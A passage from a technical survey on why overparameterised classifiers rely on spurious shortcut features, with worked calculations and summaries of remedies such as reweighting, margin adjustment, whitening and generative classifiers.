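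A model calibrated on data from before the shift may also be overconfident after it. Lin and colleagues found this in a fine-tuned image model. When they averaged its weights with another model's, reducing its share in the last layer alone left the average OOD accuracy at 63.0%, while reducing it in every layer raised the accuracy to 64.1%. This fits the two-part model, in which overconfidence can come from Φ as well as from w. But they chose the best share separately for each OOD test set, so the improvement is probably somewhat overstated.

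They got a better result, 64.9%, by making the fine-tuned model less confident during training. They used label smoothing, which lowers the correct class's target below 100%, and mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of examples and their labels. These methods also made the fine-tuned model itself more accurate, so better-balanced confidence may account for only part of the gain.

Giving more weight to whichever model seems more reliable on each input does not easily improve on equal weights. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes several such schemes for combining language models, based on how uncertain each model was or how much it differed from the group, and none did better than equal weights.

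## Why spare dimensions push a classifier onto the shortcut

The learned weights calculated so far assume unlimited data. With a finite training set, a model with more features than examples can usually classify every training example correctly in many ways. Some of these solutions rely on the core feature, while others rely on the shortcut and individually fit the examples where it fails. Training tends to find the solution with the smallest weights, which often uses the shortcut.

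### What it costs to memorise an example

The standard artificial data for this problem come from Sagawa and colleagues. Each example has one core feature, one spurious feature and N nuisance features, each with mean 0 and variance L/N. An example's nuisance values form its noise vector, whose squared length stays close to L as N grows. When N is much larger than the number of training examples n, the noise vectors of any two examples are almost at right angles.

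A classifier can use these noise vectors to memorise examples. An example's margin is its label y times its score, which is positive when the prediction is correct. Adding an example's noise vector, multiplied by yg/L, to the weights on the nuisance features raises its margin by g. The other margins hardly change, because the other noise vectors are nearly at right angles to this one. For the same reason, memorising an example doesn't help with new data. Memorising an example this way adds g²/L to the squared norm, the sum of the squared weights.

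The max-margin classifier is the one with the smallest norm that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches its direction if some linear classifier separates the two classes in the training data. With very many nuisance features, finding the max-margin classifier means choosing w_c and w_s to minimise

squared norm = w_c² + w_s² + (1/L) × (sum of squared shortfalls),

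where an example's shortfall is the amount by which the core and spurious features alone leave its margin below 1.

### Comparing the norms

Suppose there are 900 majority examples, whose background agrees with the label, and 100 minority examples. Let L = 1 and σ_c = 1, and let the spurious feature have no noise.

With a weight of 1 on the shortcut and 0 on the core feature, every majority example has a margin of exactly 1 and every minority example has a margin of −1. The classifier has to raise each minority margin by 2, which adds 2² = 4 to the squared norm. With 100 minority examples, the total is 1 + 100 × 4 = 401.

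With a weight of 1 on the core feature and 0 on the shortcut, the average margin is 1 in both groups, but noise leaves half of the examples below that. The average squared shortfall is half the noise variance, or 0.5, so the squared norm is 1 + 1,000 × 0.5 = 501. Using the shortcut requires a smaller norm, even though it is wrong for every minority example, because the classifier has far fewer examples to correct.

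Choosing the best weights for each strategy lowers both totals, and combining the two features lowers the total further. The table replaces sums over core noise with their expected values:

| Strategy | w_c | w_s | Squared norm | Accuracy on new minority examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Core feature only | 0.68 | 0 | 463 | 84.1% |
| Shortcut only | 0 | 0.80 | 361 | 0% |
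| Both features | 0.56 | 0.67 | 225 | 41.7% |

The last row is the max-margin classifier. It classifies all 100 minority examples in the training set correctly but gets most new ones wrong.

In the simple comparison with weights of 1, the penalty is about nσ_c²/2 for the core feature and about four times the number of minority examples for the shortcut. The shortcut therefore has the smaller penalty when the minority's share of the data is below σ_c²/8, which is 12.5% here. Noise in the spurious feature adds about σ_s²/2 to the shortcut's penalty for each majority example, so the shortcut loses its advantage if it is as noisy as the core feature.

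These results depend on how much information the spurious feature carries and hardly at all on its scale. If its values were ten times larger, the smaller weight on it would reduce the squared norm of 225 by less than 0.5, because almost all of the norm comes from memorising examples.

### Which classifier to compare with

How much harm the nuisance features do depends on what we compare against. The table below gives minority accuracy for the same core and spurious features. The last two columns are for logistic regression with unlimited data and no nuisance features. In the last column, the training loss weights minority examples more heavily so that all groups have equal total weight.

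| Majority share | Max-margin, many nuisance features | Ordinary logistic regression | Reweighted logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 90% | 41.7% | 46.1% | 84.1% |
| 99% | under 0.1% | 9.7% | 84.1% |

At a majority share of 90%, the nuisance features lower minority accuracy by only about four points compared with ordinary training, which already relies heavily on the shortcut, but by 42 points compared with reweighted training. Reweighting doesn't change the max-margin classifier, which has to reach a margin of 1 on every example regardless of its weight in the loss.

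Simulations by Sagawa and colleagues show the same pattern. The researchers used 3,000 training examples, 90% of them in the majority, with the 100 core features described earlier (σ_c = 10) and 100 spurious features (σ_s = 1). They computed random combinations of these 200 features, set negative values to zero, and trained logistic regression on the results. They varied the model's size by changing the number of combinations.

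With reweighting, a model too small to fit every training example had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%. In much larger models, worst-group error levelled off at around 55%, although average error was lower. The max-margin calculation gives about 58% for nearly the same problem. The two problems are close because averaging 100 features leaves a noise variance of 1 for the core features and 0.01 for the spurious ones. Without reweighting, worst-group error was above 48% at every model size.

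They then varied the two quantities that matter in the norm comparison, the relative sizes of the groups and the spurious-core information ratio, σ_c²/σ_s². With equally large groups, the largest models had the lowest worst-group error. When they changed the spurious noise and kept the core noise fixed, small models did better than large ones only if this ratio was at least 1. Replacing the spurious features with pure noise also removed the harm from extra size.

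### A theorem with explicit constants

Sagawa and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3, with high probability, when there are enough nuisance features and

- the majority share is at least 1 − 1/2001
- the minority has at least 100 examples
- σ_c² is at least 1
- σ_s² is at most 1/(16 log(100n_maj)), where n_maj is the number of majority examples
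- L is at most n_maj/600².

By contrast, they show that reweighted logistic regression with no nuisance features has a worst-group error below 1/4. This result assumes unlimited data, a majority share of exactly 1 − 1/2001, σ_c² = 1 and σ_s² = 0. The exact error is 15.9%, because reweighting makes the background unrelated to the label, so the classifier gives it no weight.

The conditions are extreme. The smallest training set they allow has 100 minority and 200,000 majority examples, with a spurious noise level of at most about 0.06. The proof constructs a classifier that ignores the core feature, gives the shortcut a weight of 1.3125 and raises each minority margin by 2.61. These values exceed the 1 and 2 in the simple comparison to leave room for spurious noise. The classifier's squared norm is about 1.7 + 6.8 × 100/L, or roughly 1,400 at L = 0.5. A classifier that uses only the core feature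 would need a squared norm of about 185,000.

The max-margin classifier can't have a larger norm than this construction, so it can't substantially memorise more than 0.5% of the majority. The ratio M/S, which determines accuracy within a group, must therefore be at least about 2.5 in the majority. The core feature contributes at most 1/σ_c ≤ 1, so the shortcut must contribute at least 1.5. In the minority the shortcut's contribution changes sign, so the ratio is at most 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Accuracy there is then at most about 31%, which means an error of at least about 69%. The proof's allowances for approximation lower this bound to 2/3.

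Because of the limit on L, the weights on the core and spurious features contribute almost nothing to the norm, so this theorem too is about information rather than scale.

### When the core feature is perfect

A noise-free core feature should remove the problem, because a weight of 1 on it gives every example a margin of 1 and leaves nothing to memorise. The simplest dataset in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) has a core feature equal to the label and a spurious feature equal to B or −B. It contains only four distinct points, and the max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature however strongly it correlates with the label.

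Classifiers trained on real images rely on the background even when the object's shape fully determines the label. Nagarajan and colleagues give two reasons, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

Geometric skew arises because a classifier can fit a small dataset with a smaller weight norm than a large one. When max-margin classifiers were trained on images of handwritten digits, the norm grew with the number of examples, possibly because larger datasets contain more unusual examples. A classifier using the core features can therefore fit a small minority group with a smaller norm than it needs for the whole dataset.

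Suppose fitting the whole dataset with core features alone takes a norm of 10, while fitting the minority takes a norm of 2 and leaves the majority on the correct side of zero. With B = 1, a classifier can give the shortcut a weight of 1, which gives the majority its margin but lowers the minority's margin by 1. Doubling the weights that fit the minority restores that margin. The squared norm is then 1² + 4² = 17, compared with 100 without the shortcut.

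Let κ be the ratio of the two norms, here 0.2. For B = 1, Nagarajan and colleagues state the bounds on the spurious weight as

1 − 2√κ ≤ w_s ≤ 1/κ − 1.

The lower bound leaves out a small correction, but their proof supports a stronger one:

Bw_s ≥ 1 − √(4κ² + 1/(B × norm for the whole dataset)²).

In the example, the stated bounds put w_s between 0.11 and 4, and the stronger bound raises the lower limit to 0.59. When the minority is as hard to fit as the whole dataset, κ = 1 and the upper bound is zero, so the classifier puts no weight on the shortcut.

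This depends on the shortcut's scale. With B = 0.1, the shortcut would need a weight of 10, and the squared norm would be 10² + 4² = 116, more than the 100 needed to use the core features alone. The lower bound is then negative, so it guarantees nothing.

### A perfect core feature and a large shortcut

Nuisance features can create a geometric skew even with a single, noise-free core feature. Suppose the majority is too large to memorise, so that the core and spurious features together have to give it a margin of 1. If the shortcut contributes u to this margin, the core feature contributes 1 − u, and each minority example falls short by 2u. The squared norm is

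(1 − u)² + u²/B² + 4n_min u²/L,

where n_min is the number of minority examples. At the minimum, the shortcut's contribution divided by the core feature's is

1 / (1/B² + 4n_min/L).

With 100 minority examples and L = 1,000, this ratio is 0.71 at B = 1 and 2.4 at B = 10. With very many nuisance features, this increase in B lowers minority accuracy from 100% to 0%, although the larger shortcut carries the same information. The shortcut can outweigh the core feature only if B is above 1 and L is more than four times the number of minority examples. With L = 1, as in the first example, no value of B is large enough.

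Puli, Zhang and colleagues (*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, 2023) show that this can happen even when there are fewer features than examples. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 features and B = 10. The shortcut agreed with the label in 90% of training examples and in 10% of test examples. After 50,000 passes over the data, the training loss was about one billionth, but test accuracy was below 40%. The classifier was right on about 90% of new majority examples and 30% of new minority examples.

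The classifier had too few features to memorise all 1,000 examples, but it only had to memorise the minority, about 100 examples. It can do this by multiplying each minority example's noise vector by its label and using the sum as weights. This raises each minority margin in proportion to the number of dimensions d, while the random changes to majority margins grow only with √d.

Puli and colleagues prove that the shortcut contributes more than the perfect core feature, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), if n is large enough, the minority has fewer than n/10 examples and

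d ≥ C₁ n_min log(3n) and B > C₂√(d/n_min).

The theorem doesn't give values for the constants C₁ and C₂, so it shows how the requirements grow with the size of the problem but not whether a particular dataset meets them. When a dataset meets them, minority accuracy on new data is at most 50%.

In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of nuisance features by training a classifier with and without them. The shortcut was correct for 90% of the training examples, and they scaled it up fivefold so that the classifier would learn it faster. In both cases, the classifier learned the shortcut first. Without nuisance features, it could reduce the remaining errors only by using the core feature, and it became accurate on both groups. With nuisance features, it memorised the minority examples and kept using the shortcut.

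They claim in a theorem that such a classifier ends up predicting the background instead of the label if the number of nuisance features is much larger than log n. This condition is too weak, because no weights on the nuisance features can memorise all the minority examples if those examples far outnumber the features. Puli and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem by requiring a number of nuisance features that grows with the size of the minority.

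### Slow convergence

Statistical skew can occur even when the max-margin classifier ignores the shortcut, because gradient descent may take extremely long to reach that classifier. In the four-point dataset with B = 1, Nagarajan and colleagues solve the training process exactly for the exponential loss, e^(−margin), which behaves much like the logistic loss. If the shortcut agrees with the label in a share ρ of examples and both weights start at zero, then after training time t

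w_c + w_s = log(1 + 2ρt)

w_c − w_s = log(1 + 2(1 − ρ)t).

The sum determines the margin of the majority and the difference determines that of the minority. For ρ = 0.9, the ratio of the weights is:

| Training time t | w_s/w_c |
|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08 |

At the start, every example affects the weights equally strongly, so w_s grows 2ρ − 1 = 0.8 times as fast as w_c. Later, the majority examples have larger margins and affect the weights less. This corrects the imbalance only slowly, because by then the loss is small for all examples and the weights hardly move. The spurious weight levels off at ½ log(ρ/(1 − ρ)), or 1.1, without ever shrinking, so the ratio w_s/w_c falls only because the core weight keeps growing logarithmically. Reducing the ratio to 0.01 would take a training time of about 10⁴⁸.

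For t ≥ 1, the ratio always lies between

log((1 + 2ρ)/(3 − 2ρ)) / log(1 + 3t) and log(ρ/(1 − ρ)) / log(1 + 2t).

Both bounds are zero at ρ = 0.5 and increase with ρ. Nagarajan and colleagues prove similar bounds, also proportional to 1/log t, for more general data with perfectly predictive core features and no geometric skew.

A ratio below 1 doesn't cause errors on these four points, even if the background reverses. If the background also became more extreme after the shift, with values of ±10 instead of ±1, the classifier would misclassify the minority until the ratio fell to 0.1, at about t = 100,000. A noisy core feature would also make a smaller minority margin more harmful.

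To separate the two skews in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a dataset whose majority and minority images were identical except for the added spurious feature. They then copied the majority images until there were ten for every minority image. Copying doesn't change which classifiers fit the data or the norm required to fit it, so there was still no geometric skew. Networks trained on the unbalanced set nevertheless relied more on the spurious feature, on both handwritten digits and small colour photographs.

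The start of training depends on both scale and correlation. In the four-point data with a general B, the shortcut's contribution to the score initially grows B²(2ρ − 1) times as fast as the core feature's. At ρ = 0.9, it grows faster if B is above 1.12. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a similar condition for wide neural networks:

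strength of the spurious feature × (2ρ − 1) > strength of the core feature.

They don't define "strength", but in the linear case it corresponds to the squared scale. When the condition holds, the network's expected margin is positive in the majority and negative in the minority for some period at the start of training. The result doesn't determine how long this lasts or whether the minority margin later becomes positive.

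### How regularisation changes reliance on the shortcut

A preference for small weights can also come from an explicit penalty. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* analyses linear regression with a ridge penalty when the numbers of features and examples are both large. The label depends only on the core features and random noise, so the spurious features predict it only through their correlation with the core ones. The paper measures the model's reliance on the spurious features by replacing an input's core features with those of an unrelated input, then computing the covariance between the model's output and the original label. Because the original core features have been removed, any covariance must come from the spurious ones.

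With no penalty and more examples than features, the classifier's expected reliance on the spurious features is zero, because they add no information beyond the core features. Increasing the penalty first raises this reliance, then returns it to zero as the classifier's whole output shrinks.

The calculation is simple with one feature of each kind. Let the core feature have variance 1, the spurious feature variance v, and their correlation be 0.8. With an effective penalty τ, the paper's formula becomes

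reliance = 0.64vτ / ((1 + τ)(v + τ) − 0.64v).

| Penalty τ | v = 0.25 | v = 1 | v = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The spurious feature carries the same information in all three columns, so the differences between them come entirely from its scale, which matters only when there is a penalty. With many spurious features, the paper's upper bound on the classifier's reliance on them grows with their largest variance in any direction. A uniform background, whose pixels vary together, has a large variance in a few directions. In an experiment with photographs of boats and trucks, reliance on the background fell as its variance became more evenly spread across directions.

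Some reliance on spurious features can reduce the error before the shift. At v = 1 and τ = 0.6, the penalty halves the core weight from 1 to 0.5 and gives the spurious feature a weight of 0.25. Ignoring label noise, the core feature alone would give a squared error of 0.25 at this reduced weight. Adding the spurious feature lowers the error to 0.11 because it makes up for some of the missing core weight. If its correlation with the core feature disappears, the error rises to 0.31.

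A penalty still helps before the shift, because it makes the weights less sensitive to noise when data is limited. The paper proves that under certain conditions, including enough examples per feature, the penalty with the lowest ID error lies in the range where reliance on the spurious features is positive and still rising. Tuning the penalty on ID data therefore produces a model that uses those features.

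In simulations by Sagawa and colleagues, a strong penalty lowered worst-group error in large reweighted models, though it raised average error. This seems to conflict with the argument above, but the penalty helped by preventing the models from memorising the minority, which had made reweighting useless. Without reweighting, worst-group error stayed high at every penalty strength they tried.

### Extra features as a hidden penalty

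A model with many more features than examples behaves as if it had a penalty even when training includes none. The standard data with many nuisance features show why. Among all least-squares solutions that fit every training label exactly, the one with the smallest norm chooses w_c and w_s to minimise

average squared error from the core and spurious features + (L/n)(w_c² + w_s²).

The noise vectors absorb whatever error the core and spurious features leave, which adds to the objective a term proportional to the square of that error. The problem is therefore ridge regression on the core and spurious features with a penalty of L/n.

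*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* proves a similar result for models that compute p random nonlinear features from D inputs, where p is much larger than n. Their predictions approach those of linear regression on the original inputs with the penalty

(D/μ₁²) × (r²/n + λ/p).

Here λ is the explicit penalty, μ₁ measures the linear part of the nonlinear function, and r² is the squared size of the remaining, nonlinear part. The nonlinear part gives each training example its own direction, nearly orthogonal to the others, so it acts like a noise vector.

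The first term doesn't depend on p, so the hidden penalty remains when λ is zero and doesn't keep growing as the model gets larger. It shrinks with more data or a more nearly linear function. In simulations with 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, the hidden penalty was about 0.05 for the tanh function, and the model relied on the spurious features without any explicit penalty. For a nearly linear function, the penalty was about 0.005 and the model's reliance on those features was close to zero.

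## Reweighting, whitening and generative classifiers as remedies

A classifier that fits every training example may rely on the shortcut because it then has fewer examples to memorise. The remedies differ in how they change the core, spurious and nuisance weights, and in whether someone must label which training examples belong to the minority.

### Why reweighting loses its effect

The most common remedy is reweighting. For instance, if there are nine majority examples for every minority one, each minority example counts nine times in the training loss. As we have seen, reweighting doesn't change the max-margin classifier.

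The exponential loss shows how the effect wears off during training. Multiplying an example's loss by a weight ω gives

ω × e^(−margin) = e^(−(margin − log ω)),

so a weight of nine has the same effect as lowering the example's margin by log 9, or about 2.2. Early in training, when margins are near zero, that is a large change. Once the classifier fits every example, the margins keep growing, and a fixed difference of 2.2 has less and less influence on the direction of the weights.

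*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) proves this for the logistic loss, including for methods that change the weights during training. If the training error goes to zero and the classifier's direction converges, it converges to the max-margin direction. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) adds that reweighting doesn't change the 1/log t convergence rate, though it may speed up training at first if the examples with the smallest margins get the largest weights. A very small ridge penalty doesn't help either, because logistic regression on separable data approaches the max-margin classifier as the penalty shrinks to zero (*A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, 2025).

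Reweighting still affects the classifier if the data are not separable, if a larger penalty keeps the classifier's coefficients finite, or if training stops early, so it can work in practice. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) gives each example its own weight and reports better worst-group accuracy on three image datasets than other methods that use group labels only for validation.

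### Requiring larger margins in the minority

In 2021, Kini and colleagues proposed a loss that multiplies each example's margin by a group-specific factor Δ. Unlike a weight on the loss, Δ still affects the classifier after it has fitted every example. Gradient descent then approaches the classifier of smallest norm that gives each example a margin of at least 1/Δ, so a smaller Δ for the minority requires larger margins on minority examples.

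The previous section's example with 900 majority and 100 minority examples shows what this does to the weights. The required majority margin stays at 1:

| Required minority margin | w_s/w_c | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 | 99% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 95% | 65% |
| 5.2 | 0 | 84% | 84% |
| 9 | −0.22 | 78% | 89% |

The classifier still memorises examples through the nuisance features, but relying on the spurious feature now leaves each minority example further short of its required margin. The spurious weight is zero at a required margin of 5.2. At larger margins it is negative, and the majority group has the lower accuracy.

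In *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis prove bounds on the worst-group error with and without this adjustment. Every feature in their model has noise level 1. Let D_c and D_s be the Mahalanobis distances of the core and spurious blocks, d the total number of features, n the number of examples and τ the number of majority examples per minority example. They set Δ roughly proportional to group size, and find

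error with adjusted margins ≤ Φ(−c(D_c + D_s)/√d)

error without ≥ Φ(−c′(D_c + D_s)√(n/d) × [1/τ + (D_c − D_s)/(D_c + D_s) + a small term]).

The constants c and c′ are unspecified, and the small term shrinks as the total signal grows. The second bound holds no matter how heavily the loss weights the minority. If the core and spurious blocks are equally informative, the middle term in the brackets is zero and the bound rises towards 50% as the imbalance grows. The first bound doesn't contain τ.

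The theorem requires the core block to be at least as informative as the spurious one, and d to be much larger than both n² and n(D_c + D_s). With so many features, the classifier is approximately a sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label and its required margin. Majority examples add to the spurious weights and minority examples subtract from them. The two contributions cancel when the required margins are inversely proportional to group size.

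This approximation also gives numbers that the bounds leave open. For adjusted margins, the ratio M/S is about

2D_c × √(n_maj n_min/(nd))

in both groups. With 190 majority and 10 minority examples, D_c = D_s = 4,000 and 100 million features, adjusting the margins raises minority accuracy from about 71% to 99%. The formula also shows that a very small minority remains a problem, because for strong imbalance the ratio is nearly proportional to √n_min.

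The setting in the table above falls outside this regime. Its noise vectors are short, so the classifier relies heavily on the core and spurious features to fit the data, and the inverse-proportional rule, which gives a margin of 9, overcorrects. A practitioner would therefore have to tune the margins, and would also need group labels for the training data.

Ordinary loss weights are still useful early in training, because a small Δ initially reduces the influence of minority examples on the classifier's weights. Behnia and colleagues correct this with loss weights that give both groups equal total influence at the start. In their simulation with 200 examples and equally informative blocks, the worst-group error did not fall as the number of features grew unless the margins were adjusted, in which case it fell nearly to zero.

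### When no classifier that fits the data can be stable

Wald and colleagues prove a more general negative result that covers every method that fits all the training examples, not only the max-margin classifier. Their training data come from two environments with N₁ and N₂ examples. The core signal has the same mean in both, while the spurious mean is multiplied by θ₁ = 1 in the first and by θ₂ in the second. The core and spurious directions are random and not given to the learner, so that no algorithm can have the right answer built in.

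For any sample sizes above 65, they show that there are datasets of this kind with the following properties, each holding with a probability of at least 99%:

- A simple average of the examples, each multiplied by its label, classifies all the training data correctly.
- Any learned classifier that does so with a chosen minimum margin has an error of at least 50% for some θ between −1 and 1.
- A method that doesn't fit every example has an error below any chosen target for every such θ.

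The core direction also separates the training data in these datasets if the target error is low enough. A stable classifier can therefore fit all the training data, but no algorithm can reliably distinguish it from the unstable ones.

A simplified version of the argument shows where the conditions come from. In very many dimensions, a learner can find the core direction only through the training examples, so the classifier is effectively a weighted sum of them. Let B₁ and B₂ be the total coefficients on the examples from each environment, after multiplying each example by its label. Let r_c and r_s be the lengths of the core and spurious mean vectors. With θ₂ = 0,

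core contribution = r_c²(B₁ + B₂)

spurious contribution = r_s²B₁.

To ignore the shortcut, the classifier would need B₁ = 0. But each example's margin comes mostly from its own coefficient, so fitting the first environment requires positive coefficients there. Scale the coefficients so that their squares add up to 1, and let γ be the smallest margin relative to the length of the noise vectors. Then B₁ is at least N₁γ and B₂ is at most √N₂. The spurious contribution is therefore at least as large as the core contribution whenever

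r_s²/r_c² ≥ 1 + √N₂/(N₁γ).

With N₁ = 800, N₂ = 100 and γ = 1/120, the right-hand side is 2.5. It rises to 16 if γ is ten times smaller, so classifiers that barely fit the data fail only when the shortcut is much stronger than the core signal. The full theorem has the same condition with an extra constant factor. It also requires both signals to be weak. When noise vectors have length 1, r_c² and r_s² can be at most a small constant divided by the total number of examples.

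This result is consistent with the success of adjusted margins because the two involve different data. Adjusted margins rely on minority examples, on which the shortcut points to the wrong class, corresponding to θ₂ = −1. These examples subtract from the spurious weights, so a classifier can fit all the training data and still cancel the shortcut. Wald and colleagues require θ₂ to be above −N₁γ/√(288N₂), which is −0.04 for the numbers above, so the shortcut is at most slightly reversed in their second environment. The theorem covers every θ₂ only if N₂ is below N₁²γ²/288. Even with the largest γ they allow and only 66 examples in the second environment, this requires about 304,000 examples in the first.

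### A two-stage method

The method that succeeds splits the data from each environment in half. It uses one half to train a separate classifier for each environment, then uses the other half to choose weights v₁ and v₂ for combining the two classifiers in a weighted sum. The weights must be chosen so that the combined classifier's average score for the positive class is the same in both environments.

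Apart from sampling noise, the combined classifier has a spurious part proportional to v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂. The constraint forces this sum to zero, because otherwise the average score would differ between the environments. For example, with θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0.5, setting v₁ = −0.5 and v₂ = 1 cancels the spurious part and leaves half of the core part. The negative v₁ also reverses the first classifier's fit to the examples it memorised, so the combined classifier does not fit them. If the two environments are nearly identical, removing the spurious part also removes nearly all of the core part.

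Wald and colleagues simulated 800 examples with θ₁ = 1 and 100 with θ₂ = 0, and compared the two-stage method with five others designed to produce stable classifiers, including IRM. With few dimensions, these five had much higher worst-case accuracy than ordinary training. As the number of dimensions grew, they fitted all the training data and their advantage faded, while the two-stage method remained accurate.

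They also tested a version on the Waterbirds photographs, aiming for similar false negative rates on land and water backgrounds. In ordinary training, a penalty for unequal rates stopped working at about 1,000 features, when the classifier began to fit every example. In the two-stage method, the penalty reduced the difference by a modest 20% on average, regardless of the number of features. The method still needs to know which environment each training example came from.

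### Whitening the data

Whitening needs no group or environment labels. It centres the data, then rotates and rescales them so that the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1. This removes the advantage that large-scale features have when training is biased towards small weights. Holstege and colleagues show that the max-margin classifier on whitened data minimises the average squared margin, subject to every margin being at least 1. Using the shortcut to give the majority unnecessarily large margins therefore does not help meet this objective.

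Their theorem gives the limiting weights when the number of nuisance features q exceeds the number of examples n and both grow with the ratio ψ = q/n fixed. The core and spurious features have the same noise variance σ², and the spurious feature is then multiplied by γ, which here is a scale and no longer a margin. Translated back to the original features, and with m for the training correlation between label and attribute, the weights are

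w_c = (1 + σ² − m²) / ((1 + σ²)² − m²)

γw_s = mσ² / ((1 + σ²)² − m²)

(squared norm of the nuisance weights)/n = ψσ²w_c / (L(ψ − 1)),

where L is again the squared length of the nuisance vector. For σ² = 0.01 and m = 0.8, the core weight is 0.97 and the rescaled spurious weight γw_s is 0.02.

The first two are the least-squares weights for unlimited data. Whitening thus removes the extra reliance on the shortcut that comes from spare dimensions, but not the reliance that comes from a noisy core feature. With σ² = 1, the weights would be 0.40 and 0.24.

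The limits can also be far from the weights at realistic sample sizes. The proof shows that when q > n, the whitened classifier is the smallest-norm classifier, in the original units, that gives every training example a margin of exactly 1. It still memorises, and its core and spurious weights are approximately those of ridge regression with a penalty of L(1/n − 1/q). The penalty disappears in the limit, but not at n = 1,000 with L = 400 and γ = 5, the values in the paper's simulation. There the approximation gives:

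| Nuisance features | w_c | γw_s | Noise from nuisance weights (standard deviation) | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,010 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 83% |
| 1,100 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 98% |
| 2,000 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 93% |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 83% |

When q is close to n, some combinations of nuisance features hardly vary in the training data. Whitening magnifies these combinations, and the classifier uses them to fit the labels, which adds a lot of noise to its predictions on new data. When q is much larger than n, this noise shrinks, but the shortcut regains weight. The scale γ also matters again. With 2,000 nuisance features, reducing γ from 5 to 1 lowers the ratio of γw_s to w_c from 0.44 to 0.29.

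In the simulation, the background agreed with the label in 90% of training examples and 50% of test examples. Whitening gave nearly perfect accuracy in every group when q was below n, and remained far better than ordinary logistic regression when q was above n. Plain whitening did badly at q = n, as the calculation suggests, so for their main experiments Holstege and colleagues used a shrinkage estimator, which adjusts the estimated variances to make them more reliable.

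Holstege and colleagues also whitened the features of trained networks before fitting a new last layer. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardisation, which gives each feature a variance of 1 but leaves the correlations between them. Whitening also helped on CelebA. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the difference was not statistically significant. The spurious feature there is the presence of negation words, which they suggest may not correspond to high-variance directions. If the core feature has a larger variance than the spurious one, whitening removes a helpful bias towards the core feature.

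### Generative classifiers

A discriminative classifier, such as logistic regression, learns to predict the label from the input. A generative classifier learns what the inputs in each class look like, then chooses the class under which a new input is most probable. LDA is the simplest Gaussian version. With Σ for the covariance matrix that the classes share, its weights are

w = Σ⁻¹ × (difference between the class means).

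This is almost the formula for the whitened classifier, which uses the covariance of all the data instead of the covariance within classes.

LDA can resist the shortcut because, like least squares, it treats examples where the shortcut disagrees with the label as noise. If a background coded as ±B agrees with the label 90% of the time, its class means are ±0.8B and its variance within each class is 0.36B². Increasing B doesn't give the background more influence, because the variance grows with the square of the mean. A core feature with class means ±1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.15 has a within-class variance of only 0.0225, so LDA relies on it almost entirely. If the standard deviation rises to 0.6, the core feature loses most of this advantage.

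In simulations at the lower noise level, Li and colleagues found that LDA needed as few as 16 training examples to give the shortcut almost no weight, while logistic regression needed thousands. The two had similar ID accuracy, but LDA was much more accurate on the minority.

To find out when each method wins, they fixed the training set at 32 examples with 1,024 dimensions and varied the shortcut's scale, the nuisance variance and the core noise. The resulting phase diagrams have three main regions:

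| Nuisance variance | More accurate ID | More accurate OOD |
|---|---|---|
| High | LDA | LDA |
| Moderate, with a fairly strong shortcut | Logistic regression | LDA |
| Low | Logistic regression | Logistic regression |

Large nuisance features make memorisation easier, which harms logistic regression most. When nuisance features are small, LDA loses its advantage. LDA very rarely beat logistic regression in distribution without also beating it out of distribution. As the core noise increased, LDA relied more on both the shortcut and the nuisance features. A generative classifier thus gives more weight to the features that vary least within a class, which can include a reliable shortcut.

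Li and colleagues then trained much larger generative models, using diffusion models for images and autoregressive language models for text. The table compares their accuracy with that of discriminative networks. "Shifted" means worst-group accuracy, or accuracy on a new hospital for the tissue slides, and that column gives the best of four discriminative methods:

| Dataset | Ordinary training, ID | Generative, ID | Best discriminative, shifted | Generative, shifted |
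|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 62.8% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 90.6% | 79.8% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative models did better than the discriminative models after the shift on all five datasets, but the margin on CelebA was only half a point, and on CivilComments their ID accuracy was nearly 11 points lower. All the models in the table were trained from scratch, and the discriminative models would probably have done better on the small Waterbirds dataset with pretraining. On CelebA, however, fine-tuning a pretrained discriminative network did not remove the difference between the two kinds of model in how OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy.

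The improvement probably occurs because a discriminative network learns little more from majority examples once the shortcut classifies them correctly. A generative model can always model an input better, so it keeps learning from both groups. On CivilComments, the majority's influence on training soon vanished in the discriminative model but not in the generative one, which supports this explanation. Training a discriminative model to predict the text as well as the label didn't help. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% when trained on the label alone. The main drawback of the diffusion classifier is that it has to run its network many times for each class to classify one image.

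### Adversarial perturbations

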